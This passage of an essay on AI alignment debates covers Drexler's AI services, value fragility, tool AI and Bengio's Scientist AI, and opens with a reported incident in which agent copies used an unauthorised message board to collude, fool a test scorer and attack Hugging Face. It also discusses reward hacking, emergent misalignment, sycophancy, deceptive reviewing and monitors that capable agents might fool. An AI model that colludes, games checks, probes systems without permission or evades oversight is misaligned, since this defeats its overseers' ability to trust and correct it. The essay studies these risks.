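Task difficulty also affected what agents discussed on the board. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. An agent with a solvable task could solve it, while agents with impossible tasks all needed a way to fool the scorer.

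It is harder to tell whether the agents had a common goal. OpenAI scored each agent on its own task, so they didn't start with one. METR had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. They classified 97 as interested in the scorer, but only 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and METR didn't check the classifications closely. The figures suggest that most agents joined because they expected the attack to reveal something useful, and that some also wanted to help others.

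One incident isn't enough to separate these causes. Researchers could test them by giving the same impossible tasks to models from several companies, or by giving copies of one model tasks they can solve. If the models from different companies cooperated just as readily, shared training would matter less than the incident suggests.

The incident also tests Drexler's conditions. The agents were alike, dealt with each other repeatedly, and could all read the board. One agent defected, calling the activity malicious and refusing to take part, but the attack went on without it. Drexler's design gives some systems the job of exposing the others, whereas these agents had all started with tasks from the same test.

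He thought that one of his conditions, a large number of systems, would make collusion harder, but this is true only if most of them have to join. In the attack on Hugging Face, any agent that found a way in could share it with all the others, so each additional agent made success more likely.

The incident is therefore weak evidence against the claim that developers can prevent collusion, but stronger evidence against Drexler's expectation that they would have practical reasons to prefer the conditions needed to prevent it. It was convenient for OpenAI to run thousands of copies of the same model on the same test with a shared software service, and that created most of the conditions that make collusion easier.

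Independent checking was difficult even afterwards. METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, some of which came from other copies of the same model. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. METR didn't catch the reviewing model lying, but couldn't rule it out.

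People also failed to act on a warning. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using the shared service as a message board, but the response team advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI wiped that board in early July while dealing with a related break-in, and other agents set up a new one within days.

OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer it uses in its products on records of the incident, and says the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. It also found that its ChatGPT setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during these tests. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI was checking for behaviour it already knew about. It recommends several overlapping, independent controls, so that agents have to defeat all of them at once.

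### Would power-seeking parts take over?

Some people who worry about AI think that a loose group of systems would eventually become dangerous, even if it started out harmless. Parts of the group that seek power would tend to gain resources, and therefore more influence over what the group did next. This could happen among companies, among the AIs in a company, or inside a single AI. On this view, not having a dominant agent would only delay a disaster.

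A small calculation shows what the argument needs. Suppose one AI system in a thousand seeks power, and that these systems spread 5% faster than the others each month. Their number relative to the others then grows by a factor of 1.05 a month, and they make up half of all systems after about 142 months, or almost 12 years. Now suppose that developers find and remove 10% of the power-seeking systems each month. The factor becomes 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.945, and the power-seekers gradually disappear. In general, they spread only if

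(1 + *s*) × (1 − *r*) > 1

where *s* is their advantage in growth and *r* is the share that people remove.

A defender of the argument can reply that *r* will change. Systems that seek power have a reason to hide it, and developers will fail to remove those that hide it best. Selection would then act on traits that nobody was checking. This reply is plausible, but it makes the argument a claim about how well people can detect power-seeking rather than a law about all loose systems.

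Drexler accepts part of the argument. He notes that evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors, and says that harmful agents emerging by accident from AI services must be a real concern. But he thinks that developers select AI systems for usefulness, and that agents with lasting goals are only a small part of the systems they could build. He also rejects some people's claim that a loose group of systems would turn itself into a single agent to gain power. This claim is circular, because a group can't act on such a plan unless it is already something like an agent.

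OpenAI's training records give some support to both sides. Training sometimes rewarded models that broke the rules but got the right result, because the scoring checked only the result. In one training run, models became more likely to probe computer systems they had no permission to use. Selection for usefulness thus produced behaviour nobody wanted. But the models were trying to finish their tasks, so this isn't evidence that they wanted power for its own sake.

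By 25 July, OpenAI had also stopped all training and use of the systems responsible, which were the experimental model and the models derived from it. That was 12 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and about two months after an OpenAI team first saw an agent using an unauthorised message board.

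## How close to perfect must an AI's goals be?

OpenAI could stop the systems behind the Hugging Face attack because they weren't powerful enough to keep it from doing so. The perfect-alignment premise is about an AI so powerful that nobody can switch it off or change its goals. People would have to live with any mistakes in those goals, and according to the premise, even a small mistake would be catastrophic.

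### One missing value

Yudkowsky made the classic argument that an AI's goals must be close to perfect in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that reliably inherits the details of human morality. He would welcome a future that didn't look human, even a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures and life stories he couldn't understand, but he thought that a future without human values would almost certainly be dull.

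Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. An AI with every human value except the dislike of repetition could find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another AI might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether the discovery or friend was real. A third might value everything except conscious experience and fill the universe with achievements that nobody was there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure this is possible.

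He didn't expect such an AI to notice the gap and fill it. People want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve. Most possible agents would explore only as long as exploring was useful and then repeat the best option they had found. Elsewhere he compared a goal that is 90% right to a phone number with nine correct digits out of ten, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted to call.

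Yudkowsky accepted that some errors would do much less harm, writing that "Not every single blow will shatter all value". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites a related point by the AI researcher Katja Grace, that these examples are very specific kinds of small difference because each one removes a value completely. They don't show what would happen if an AI had all human values but got each slightly wrong.

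The LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fairly robust once somebody has fully spelled them out, but fragile when somebody first has to define them. One reader added that the world can produce a lot of something, such as carbon dioxide, without anyone trying to maximise it. That is true of by-products, but friendship is not a by-product of making paperclips.

Grace has also pointed out that AI can draw convincing human faces, although nobody wrote down exactly what a face is. Small errors in what the AI has learned don't lead it to draw faces with three noses. The usual reply is that drawing a typical face is different from searching all possible images for the one that a face detector scores highest, which may look nothing like a face. If so, the danger comes partly from searching for the highest score.

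### A goal that leaves something out

Carlsmith calls the general version of this reply "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Two goals may agree closely in ordinary situations, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger range, where the agreement may break down. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, because it leaves open when and why the agreement breaks down.

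Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about one case where it does. Here is a small example of the same kind. Suppose people care about two things, *a* and *b*, and have 100 units of resources to divide between them. The value of the result is

*V* = ln *a* + ln *b*, with *a* + *b* = 100

The logarithms mean that each extra unit of something is worth less than the one before. Developers tell an AI to raise *a* but forget to mention *b*. The AI starts at *a* = 10 and takes whatever it needs from *b*.

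| *a* | *b* | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 (the best possible) |
| 60 | 40 | 7.78 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | −4.61 |

Every increase in *a* makes people better off until *a* reaches 50. At 60 the AI has gone too far, but the loss is tiny. People become worse off than when they started only after *a* passes 90. The value then falls faster and faster, with no lowest point, because ln *b* falls without limit as *b* approaches zero.

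The developers make the same mistake in every row, but the harm depends on how hard and how long the AI pursues the goal, as well as on the mistake itself. An AI that moved one unit a day would improve matters for 40 days, and its developers would then have another 40 days before they were worse off than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers any number of things that people care about. It relies on these assumptions:

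- The AI's goal mentions only some of those things, and never changes.
- More of anything is always better, but everything draws on shared, limited resources.
- Pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one of the things left out can fall to a very low level.
- The AI keeps optimising until it gets as close as possible to the best result for its goal.

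Under these conditions, people eventually end up worse off than any given level, provided that the thing the AI's goal omits can fall far enough. This happens because, as long as some of that thing remains, the AI can take a little more and use it for something its goal does mention. One reviewer for the NeurIPS conference (2020) gave a rough summary of the theorem: an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region.

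The result depends heavily on the assumption about low levels. If *b* could never fall below 1 in the example, the value could never fall below 4.60. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a website whose total value is the sum of its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of its content and the well-being of its community. The sum of the squares of these four can't exceed 100, so the best result is 5 for each, or 20 altogether. An AI that pursued only revenue and engagement, and let the other two fall to zero, would still reach a total of about 14, which is a serious loss but not a catastrophe. NeurIPS's summary of the reviews mentions a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

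The theorem also concerns goals that omit something, rather than goals that are slightly off. Suppose the AI in the example values *b* but gives it only a tenth of the right weight. It then maximises ln *a* + 0.1 ln *b* and stops at about *a* = 91 and *b* = 9. The true value there is 6.72, however powerful the AI is and however long it runs.

But a mistake that looks much smaller can be much worse. An AI that maximises *a* + 0.99*b* gives *b* almost exactly the right weight, yet it will move everything to *a*, because its goal doesn't reflect that the last units of *b* matter most. So the size of an error isn't a reliable guide to its harm, and the premise holds only for some errors.

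### An AI that understands the mistake

Some critics think a superintelligent AI would never make such mistakes. When Yudkowsky described an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces, Hibbard replied that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy would be able to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Richard Loosemore developed this reply into a general argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). In his example, an AI whose goal is human happiness forces everyone onto a drip that keeps them blissful. We would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this, and Loosemore found it odd to call a machine that proposed it superintelligent.

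Loosemore thought these stories rely on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", in which the AI can't doubt a conclusion once it has reached it. He argued that a truly intelligent system would know that its concepts have vague edges, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it had to cut its reasoning short. If its programmers told it the drip was a mistake, it would treat their protest as evidence that it had gone wrong. He even expected such a system to find the contradiction in its own design and repair it.

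He also suggested including code that checks the AI's plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky had called this kind of check an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why the AI wouldn't first check whether they minded. In a longer version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he accused Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency overrides everything else, when designers could simply give it a low priority.

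The standard answer to Loosemore is that the AI may know what its programmers meant and not care. His argument applies to mistaken beliefs. An AI that believes people enjoy the drip can learn that they don't, but one whose goal is to put people on drips has no false belief to correct. Similarly, knowing what sex evolved for gives people no reason to stop using birth control.

The same reply applies to the checking code. It works if the AI prioritizes getting honest permission, but then its designers have already given it an important part of the right goal. They would also have to specify which actions need permission and what counts as influencing the answer.

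The Hugging Face incident supports the reply, since the agents apparently understood the test's purpose and used that knowledge to look for a way around the scorer. One agent refused to join in, which suggests that understanding sometimes leads to better behaviour but can't guarantee it.

Loosemore was also right to expect AI to be less brittle if it worked by what he called "swarm relaxation" rather than by reasoning in explicit logical statements. In swarm relaxation, many small elements adjust to one another, and no single line of code contains the goal. Today's language models are much closer to this design, and they generally interpret requests sensibly. A model asked to make someone's grandmother happy will suggest a visit rather than a dopamine drip. Developers therefore have to get a system that already understands happiness to act on that understanding, even when it could score better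 some other way, but they don't have to define happiness from scratch.

### How goals spread beyond training

Whether they can do this depends on how goals generalise, meaning what a system pursues in situations its training didn't cover. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents skilfully avoided the obstacles but ran past the coin to the end. Their skills had generalised without the intended goal, which was to get the coin. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made this failure less common.

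Language models can generalise in stranger ways. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, and some recommended that AIs enslave humans. The effect almost disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

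Anthropic found something similar later that year. It gave a model documents describing how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks it could pass that way. Once the model learned to cheat, it became more likely to deceive its developers and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, though the model still cheated.

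These results partly support Yudkowsky's worry, because a narrow flaw in training can affect seemingly unrelated behaviour. But the models were apparently learning what kind of character they were playing, and good behaviour might spread in the same way. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a few hundred examples of harmless answers were enough to restore a model that narrow training had corrupted. The models seem to have a few broad tendencies that developers can push in either direction, unlike the phone number, which fails if a single digit is wrong.

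None of the systems in these experiments was optimising without limit or able to resist retraining. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how errors get into an AI's goals than of what an all-powerful AI would do with flawed goals.

### Doing without a complete goal

Another way to avoid the premise is to build AI that doesn't need a complete description of what people value. In Section 28 of his 2019 report, Drexler argues that automating biomedical research doesn't require anyone to define human welfare. Anyone who tells one powerful agent to cure disease has to consider what else it may sacrifice, but research consists of many smaller tasks. An AI can predict how a molecule will bind to a protein, or look for errors in the design of a clinical trial, without a theory of the good life. People can still decide which diseases to study and which side effects are acceptable.

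In the example, each system would be allowed to use a few units of resources and would then stop. Leaving out *b* does little harm if nobody gives the AI enough power to use it up. This works only if the tasks really are limited and somebody considers their combined effect. A thousand projects that each take a tenth of a unit from *b* would exhaust it just as one large project would.

In Section 30 of the report, Drexler considers a harder case, in which developers have already produced opaque, self-improving systems whose goals they don't know. He assumes that they have kept copies of earlier versions, so they could go back to one and repeat the process with different data and tasks. He suggests having many systems compete to produce the most compact program that can still learn a wide range of skills. Such a program doesn't need to know much in advance. It can learn Go, for example, without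 knowing that Go is a game. Since unnecessary information would make a program less compact, the winner should contain almost no knowledge of the world and no plans for the world.

The proposal would remove unwanted goals without anyone having to find them. But the compact program still has to learn about the world before it can do much, and unwanted goals could return during that training. Language models get much of their ability from training on human writing, so they can't easily avoid this risk.

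### Correcting the goal afterwards

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that nobody ever changes the AI's goal. They also studied a model in which a person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and can give the AI a new goal or switch it off.

This isn't enough by itself, because if the AI may do anything that raises its score even slightly, it could destroy a huge amount of *b* to gain a tiny amount of *a* before the first check. In the worst case, the best policy is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the condition that the AI is efficient, meaning it takes from *b* only what it uses for *a*. They then prove that people will gain if the AI's current goal covers what matters most at the moment and the AI changes the world slowly enough compared with how often people check.

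Suppose someone checks the AI in the example after every 5 units. The AI can't get further than *a* = 55 before they notice that it has passed the best point, and the value there is still 7.81, so the flawed goal does almost no harm. If the AI could move 50 units between checks, it could go from just below the best point to leaving almost nothing for *b* before anyone looked, and the same goal would be disastrous.

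Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an AI that leaves everything its goal doesn't mention exactly as it was, so any gain for its goal is a real gain. But if people are already using all 100 units, an AI that can't touch *b* can't raise *a* either. They show that combining this restriction with regularly changing the AI's goal would, in theory, eventually lead to the best possible outcome. At each step, the person would let the AI give up some of what currently matters least to gain more of what matters most. They admit that both parts would be hard to build, since an AI would have to avoid side effects on a large and unknown list of things.

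Companies already rely on correcting models after release. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI didn't have to get the model's goals exactly right before release, because it could see the problem and still controlled the model.

The people checking the AI must be able to see what is happening to *b*, which is much harder when *b* is trust or community well-being than when it is revenue. They must also be able to intervene. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the AI must not hinder people from adjusting its goal, but by Omohundro's argument, an agent with long-term goals has a reason to hinder them. An AI that has already gained an irreversible advantage could also ignore them. So correction greatly reduces how accurate most of an AI's goals have to be, but it makes the AI's goal of letting people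 correct it more important.

### Are people aligned with one another?

Carlsmith raises a different problem for the premise, which is that humans also differ in their values. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of endless repeated bliss, or of wonderful experiences inside a simulation. Yudkowsky used these futures as examples of how all value could disappear. If a small difference in values is fatal, then these friends, given the same power, would be as dangerous to Yudkowsky as an AI that wants paperclips.

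The same argument applies to humans. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness and minimise suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about suffering. They agree about most everyday questions, such as whether to give to charity, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it to end suffering. Carlsmith adds that your own values may change a little when you read a book or fall in love. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that you shouldn't trust even yourself next week with such power. He doesn't attribute this view to Yudkowsky, but he thinks some of Yudkowsky's assumptions lead towards it.

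One possible answer, which coherent extrapolated volition also relies on, is that people would agree if they thought for long enough. Their similar brains and upbringings lend this some support, but Carlsmith calls it a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. The argument about extreme optimisation also set no lower limit on how much two sets of values must differ for it to apply, so it isn't clear that human similarity is enough.

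Another is that people's selfish wants are limited. Someone who mainly wants comfort for her family might need only a tiny share of the galaxy's resources and leave the rest for what other people value. An AI with a goal like that would be like one that stops at *a* = 60. But Carlsmith points out that if this is what makes humans safe, developers could try to build AI with limited wants too.

AI might also be easier to correct than people. Carlsmith notes that humans aren't "corrigible", the technical term for accepting correction and shutdown. A corrigible AI could be safer than a human ruler even if its values were further from ours.

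The answer he takes most seriously is that people have never relied on having identical values. They rely partly on shared norms, but also on laws, elections and the fact that nobody is strong enough to overpower everyone else. We don't usually have to find out what our neighbours would do with absolute power. On this view, much of the alignment problem is a problem about the balance of power.

Carlsmith warns that having many AIs instead of one can be false comfort, because people may be no better off if all of the AIs are indifferent to them. A reader of his essay accepted this but denied that every new agent with different values makes the rest of us worse off. If it did, the reader argued, ordinary population growth would be bad for us, since each new person also has slightly different values and reduces our share of power. The reader added that the outcome depends on details such as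 whether the AIs are warlike or tend to unite against humans.

Carlsmith himself thinks that many humans, given total power, would create a world far better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values are survivable even under extreme optimisation, so the premise is too strong as a general rule. It is still an open question whether the values of an AI trained on human writing and feedback would be close enough to ours.

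### Is perfect alignment even possible?

Two papers from 2025 argue that perfect alignment is unattainable. That claim is compatible with the premise that an all-powerful AI must be perfectly aligned to be safe. If both are true, building such an AI would be a disaster however carefully its designers worked.

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) bases its case on two mathematical results. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove, and Turing showed that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues infer that nobody can fully predict or control an AI with general intelligence, and that any system of controls placed on top of it would have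 the same limitation.

Turing's result means that no single test can determine whether every possible AI is safe, but people can still prove things about particular programs. Developers could prove that a payment system never sends more than $1,000 without a person's signature, even if an unpredictable AI decides when to request payments. An AI can also be unpredictable without being misaligned. Nobody can predict each move of a strong chess program, but everyone knows that its moves will be aimed at winning. Turing's result doesn't show that a particular AI must have bad goals, or how bad they would be.

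They propose encouraging many AIs with different goals to compete, so that none can dominate. They argue that the chance of all the AIs turning harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. If each of ten independent AIs has a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The relevant risk is 65% unless the other AIs can restrain a harmful one. In their experiments, language models debated ethical questions while a person or another model tried to change their opinions. This tests how easily models change their stated views, but not whether one AI could stop another from doing harm.

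Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need creativity, its own motivation and the ability to keep learning, since nobody can tell it in advance what to do in every situation. The same abilities would allow it to deceive and disobey. Over a long life it might also lose the good habits it started with. He concludes that people should expect no more of AI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

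Part of this conclusion follows from his definition. Minai defines general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf, so the definition applies only to agents that have interests. Drexler's services might be able to do every task people need without meeting it. The worry about losing good habits applies mainly to systems that keep learning while in use, and developers can instead release versions that don't.

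Minai's alternative is "bounded alignment", in which an AI's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. This is a sensible standard for an AI waiter. If it behaves acceptably 99.99% of the time and makes 1,000 decisions a day, it will do something unacceptable about once every ten days, and the manager can deal with it. A system that made a billion decisions a day to the same standard would do something unacceptable 100,000 times a day. Whether people could tolerate that would depend on how much damage a single bad decision could do and whether anyone could undo the damage.

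## Choosing between agents, services and systems that only predict

The harm an AI's mistakes can do depends partly on what people let it do. A hospital that wants help keeping its software patched, for example, could give the whole job to an agent, divide it among bounded services, or ask AI only for predictions and leave the work to its staff.

Software companies release patches to fix flaws, and a hospital can run into problems by installing them too slowly or too quickly. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts in England, two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the attack exploited. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals.

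### One job, three designs

In the first design, an *agent* is told to keep the hospital's systems secure and given the passwords it needs. It watches for new flaws, decides which machines to patch and when, installs the patches and deals with whatever goes wrong.

In the second, a *chain of services* does the work. One service lists the machines that have a known flaw, another tries the patch on copies of them, and a third proposes a time when nobody will need the machines. If a member of staff approves the plan, an installer applies the patch and a monitor checks that the machines still work.

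In the third, a *predictor* only answers questions. Staff might ask how likely attackers are to use a certain flaw this month, or how likely a patch is to disconnect the infusion pumps. The predictor gives them a probability, and they decide what to do and do it themselves.

| | Agent | Chain of services | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Administrator's rights on every machine | Only what each step needs, such as one machine for one hour | Copies of records, with no power to change anything |
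| Memory | Its own notes, kept for years | A shared log that staff can read | None between questions |
| Time horizon | Open-ended | Minutes or days for each service | One question |
| Testing | Long trials, because its behaviour depends on its history | Tests of each service, then of the whole chain | Comparison of its probabilities with what happens |
| Likely failures | Pursuing security at the expense of care, or taking access it shouldn't have | Gaps between services, or staff who approve everything | Wrong or self-fulfilling predictions, or staff who act too late |
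| Who answers for mistakes | The managers who gave it authority, and its developer | The person who approved the plan, and the supplier of the faulty service | The staff who acted on the answer, and the supplier if the answer was careless |

The agent is the fastest of the three and the hardest to test. Its actions in March may depend on notes it made in January, so the hospital can learn little about its second year from a week's trial. Its instruction is also open-ended, so the agent could follow it by disconnecting the patient records, which would make them very secure but leave doctors unable to read them.

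The chain is easier to test, but it can fail even if every service does its job. Suppose the copies used for testing leave out an old printer in the laboratory. The patch passes the test, a manager approves it, and the installer applies it correctly, but the laboratory can no longer print labels for blood samples.

Staff can test the predictor by checking its record. If it gave a group of patches a 10% chance each of causing trouble, about one in ten of them should have caused trouble. This works less well for rare disasters. If the predictor gives each patch a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, and the hospital installs 2,000 patches a year, staff should expect about one disaster every five years. Even if the true risk were twice as high, they would probably get through the first year without one, so they could learn little from a year's record.

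The value of human approval depends on how well people check. Suppose an AI handles 200 patches a month and makes a harmful mistake in 2% of them, independently each time. With no checks, the chance of a month without harm is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. If a person catches nine mistakes out of ten, the chance rises to 0.998²⁰⁰, or 67%. If she is so busy that she catches only one in ten, it is less than 3%, and the hospital takes on most of the risk of using an agent while working more slowly than an agent would.

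### Tool AI

The idea of using AI only for advice came up early in the argument over Friendly AI. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, didn't recommend donating to Yudkowsky's institute. He asked readers to imagine that the institute had built a superintelligent AI with a "Friendly" utility function, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if somebody switched it on. He argued that complicated plans usually fail without feedback, and that nobody could test this one first.

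He thought the institute had overlooked a safer option, which he called "tool AI". His example was Google Maps. It scores each possible route on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can ask for another, and the program has no goal that would lead it to trick her into taking the first one.

On his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure. The tool then explains the result to its user, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can choose which kind of system to build.

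Some people thought a self-improving AI would inevitably become an agent, but Karnofsky suggested running a tool through a fixed number of improvements to produce a better tool. Others thought a tool would have to act to collect data. He replied that it could work with the data it had and list what other data would help, and why.

The hardest objection was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He answered that anyone that reckless would also be too impatient to use a theory of Friendliness, so security measures would be needed to stop them. This is a fair reply to the institute, but in making it he concedes that tool AI can't protect people from those who refuse to use it.

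Yudkowsky replied that a "tool" AI sounds safe only because it is described in English. Google Maps doesn't check every possible route, and a planner looking for a way to cure a disease couldn't check every possible plan. It would have to invent good ways to search, understand what its user wants, predict the results of each plan and explain them. He thought getting these parts right would take much the same skills as building a Friendly agent.

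Explanations are a particular problem. The full reason for a move by Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was a search through more positions than any player could read. Designers could reward the AI for plans that people understand and predictions that come true, but this can also go wrong. In an example that Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The AI tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair, which fulfils the prediction and gets rid of the disease without any expense.

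This objection is strong against a planner whose reward depends on how its user reacts but, as Drexler argued in his 2019 report, weaker against one whose reward does not. Suppose developers reward a system that advises a hospital on software patches whenever the hospital avoids a break-in. The system can then earn reward by frightening staff into approving its plans. If developers instead score how accurately it forecasts what would happen if staff chose each option, frightening staff does not raise its score. Drexler warned, however, that competition may favour systems whose advice people like to hear.

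*Tools want to become agents* raises a different difficulty, which is that the best plan makes good use of the available resources, and the AI itself is one of them. If the hospital asked for the cheapest way to keep its software patched, the honest answer might be to give the AI an administrator's password. The hospital wouldn't have to accept that advice, but it could be good by every measure the hospital had mentioned.

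### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and his colleagues have worked out a more detailed design for an AI that doesn't act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it "Scientist AI". It is designed to explain observations and estimate probabilities without trying to bring about any outcome in the world.

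They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and *affordances*, meaning ways to affect the world. A completely paralysed person may be brilliant and determined but have almost no affordances. Removing any one of the three should prevent most ways of losing control. They propose eliminating goals and greatly restricting affordances, which would still allow the system to be very intelligent.

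The design has two parts. The first is a *world model*, which produces theories about what causes what. It weighs each theory *T* by how well it explains the data *D* and how briefly someone could state it:

P(*T* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *T*) × 2^(−length of *T* in bits)

Each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight. The second part is an *inference machine*, which estimates the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X* by averaging over all the theories according to their weights:

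P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × P(*T* | *D*)

Suppose the hospital tries a patch on 20 infusion pumps and two of them lose their connection. The cause could be the patch or the wireless network. The patch theory takes three more bits to state, so it starts with an eighth of the network theory's weight. But two lost connections would have a probability of 40% if the patch were at fault and only 10% if the network were. The weights are then 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.05 for the patch and 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for the network. If these are the only two theories, the probability is one third for the patch and two thirds for the network.

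Suppose installing the patch on every pump has a 90% chance of disrupting care if the patch is at fault, and a 3% chance if it isn't. The overall risk is ⅓ × 90% + ⅔ × 3%, or 32%. A system that adopted only the likelier theory, that the patch isn't at fault, would report 3%. Bengio and colleagues think ordinary training often produces this kind of overconfidence, because a model can score just as well by using one good explanation as by accounting for them all.

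The design separates the world model from the inference machine because knowing how the world works is often simpler than working out what follows from it. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. A compact world model could generate as many practice questions as the inference machine needs, so the system might learn from much less real data than today's language models.

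The world model would also treat statements as evidence, not as facts. Suppose a software company writes that a patch doesn't require a restart. A language model learns that companies write such things, whereas Scientist AI would infer possible causes of the statement, including that it is true. This is meant to produce honest answers even if some of the people who wrote the training data were lying or mistaken.

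### Keeping a predictor from acting

A system can influence the world just by answering questions. If it predicts that attackers will probably break into the records server this week, staff may disconnect the server and prevent the attack. A prediction that a sound bank will fail could make people withdraw their money and cause the failure. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The system then doesn't need to account for how its answer might change events.

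This method relies on the probability of *Y* given a supposition *X*, P(*X* and *Y*)/P(*X*), which is undefined if *X* is impossible and may be unreliable if *X* is extremely unlikely. The system should therefore refuse questions based on suppositions that its other knowledge almost rules out.

It would also start afresh with every question. Two people who asked exactly the same thing would get the same answer, and nothing from the first conversation would carry over to the second. A hidden goal therefore could not persist from one day to the next unless the system could reconstruct its situation from the wording of the questions.

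Bengio and colleagues think the system's theories are unlikely to contain a hidden agenda, because the extra instructions would make a theory longer and so reduce its starting weight. Ten extra bits would divide that weight by 1,024, and a plan to take over the world would need many more. They say this threat needs further research, which seems right, because the calculation applies to theories that somebody could write out. A neural network would only approximate the ideal calculation, and its errors need not follow the same rule.

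They also claim that more computing power would make the system safer, because its training has a single best solution and more computing would bring the system closer to it. But that solution is correct only according to the data and the language in which the system states its theories. Even with a better calculation, the hospital wouldn't learn about a faulty pump that nobody had recorded.

### Using a predictor to check agents

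People may build agents despite the risks, so Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a *guardrail* that checks an agent's proposed actions before the agent can carry them out. For example, if the hospital's agent must not interrupt patient care and proposes restarting the laboratory's server at 2 a.m., Scientist AI would check the proposal first.

1. The guardrail lists plausible readings of the rule. One covers only treatment already under way, while another also covers delays to test results.
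2. It estimates the probability that the restart would violate at least one of them.
3. If that probability is above the limit the hospital has set, it blocks the restart or refers it to a person.

The hospital therefore doesn't have to define "patient care" perfectly. When a rule is vague, the guardrail becomes more cautious, whereas an agent might choose whichever reading lets it finish the job.

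The guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent might fool it. A guardrail that capable could be expensive. It would also have to be ready by the time the most capable agents were, so developers would have to put a lot of effort into systems that don't act. Bengio and colleagues aren't sure that a guardrail could guarantee safety even then, especially if the agent hid its aims.

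The 2025 paper is a research plan. Its proposed methods for finding theories had worked only in specialised fields, on theories short enough for a fairly small network to produce, and nobody had shown that they would work at the scale of the leading models. In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the design.

In the short term, the plan is to adapt existing language models as guardrails. Companies already use similar guardrails, such as the OpenAI reviewer that would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face incident. But a reviewer based on an ordinary language model learned partly by imitating people, and lacks the explicit theories and averaged probabilities that are supposed to make Scientist AI trustworthy.

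### Why tools may lose to agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that systems which only give advice will lose out to agents because agents cost less to use and learn better. The word "want" in the title is figurative and means that users would keep finding reasons to let their tools act.

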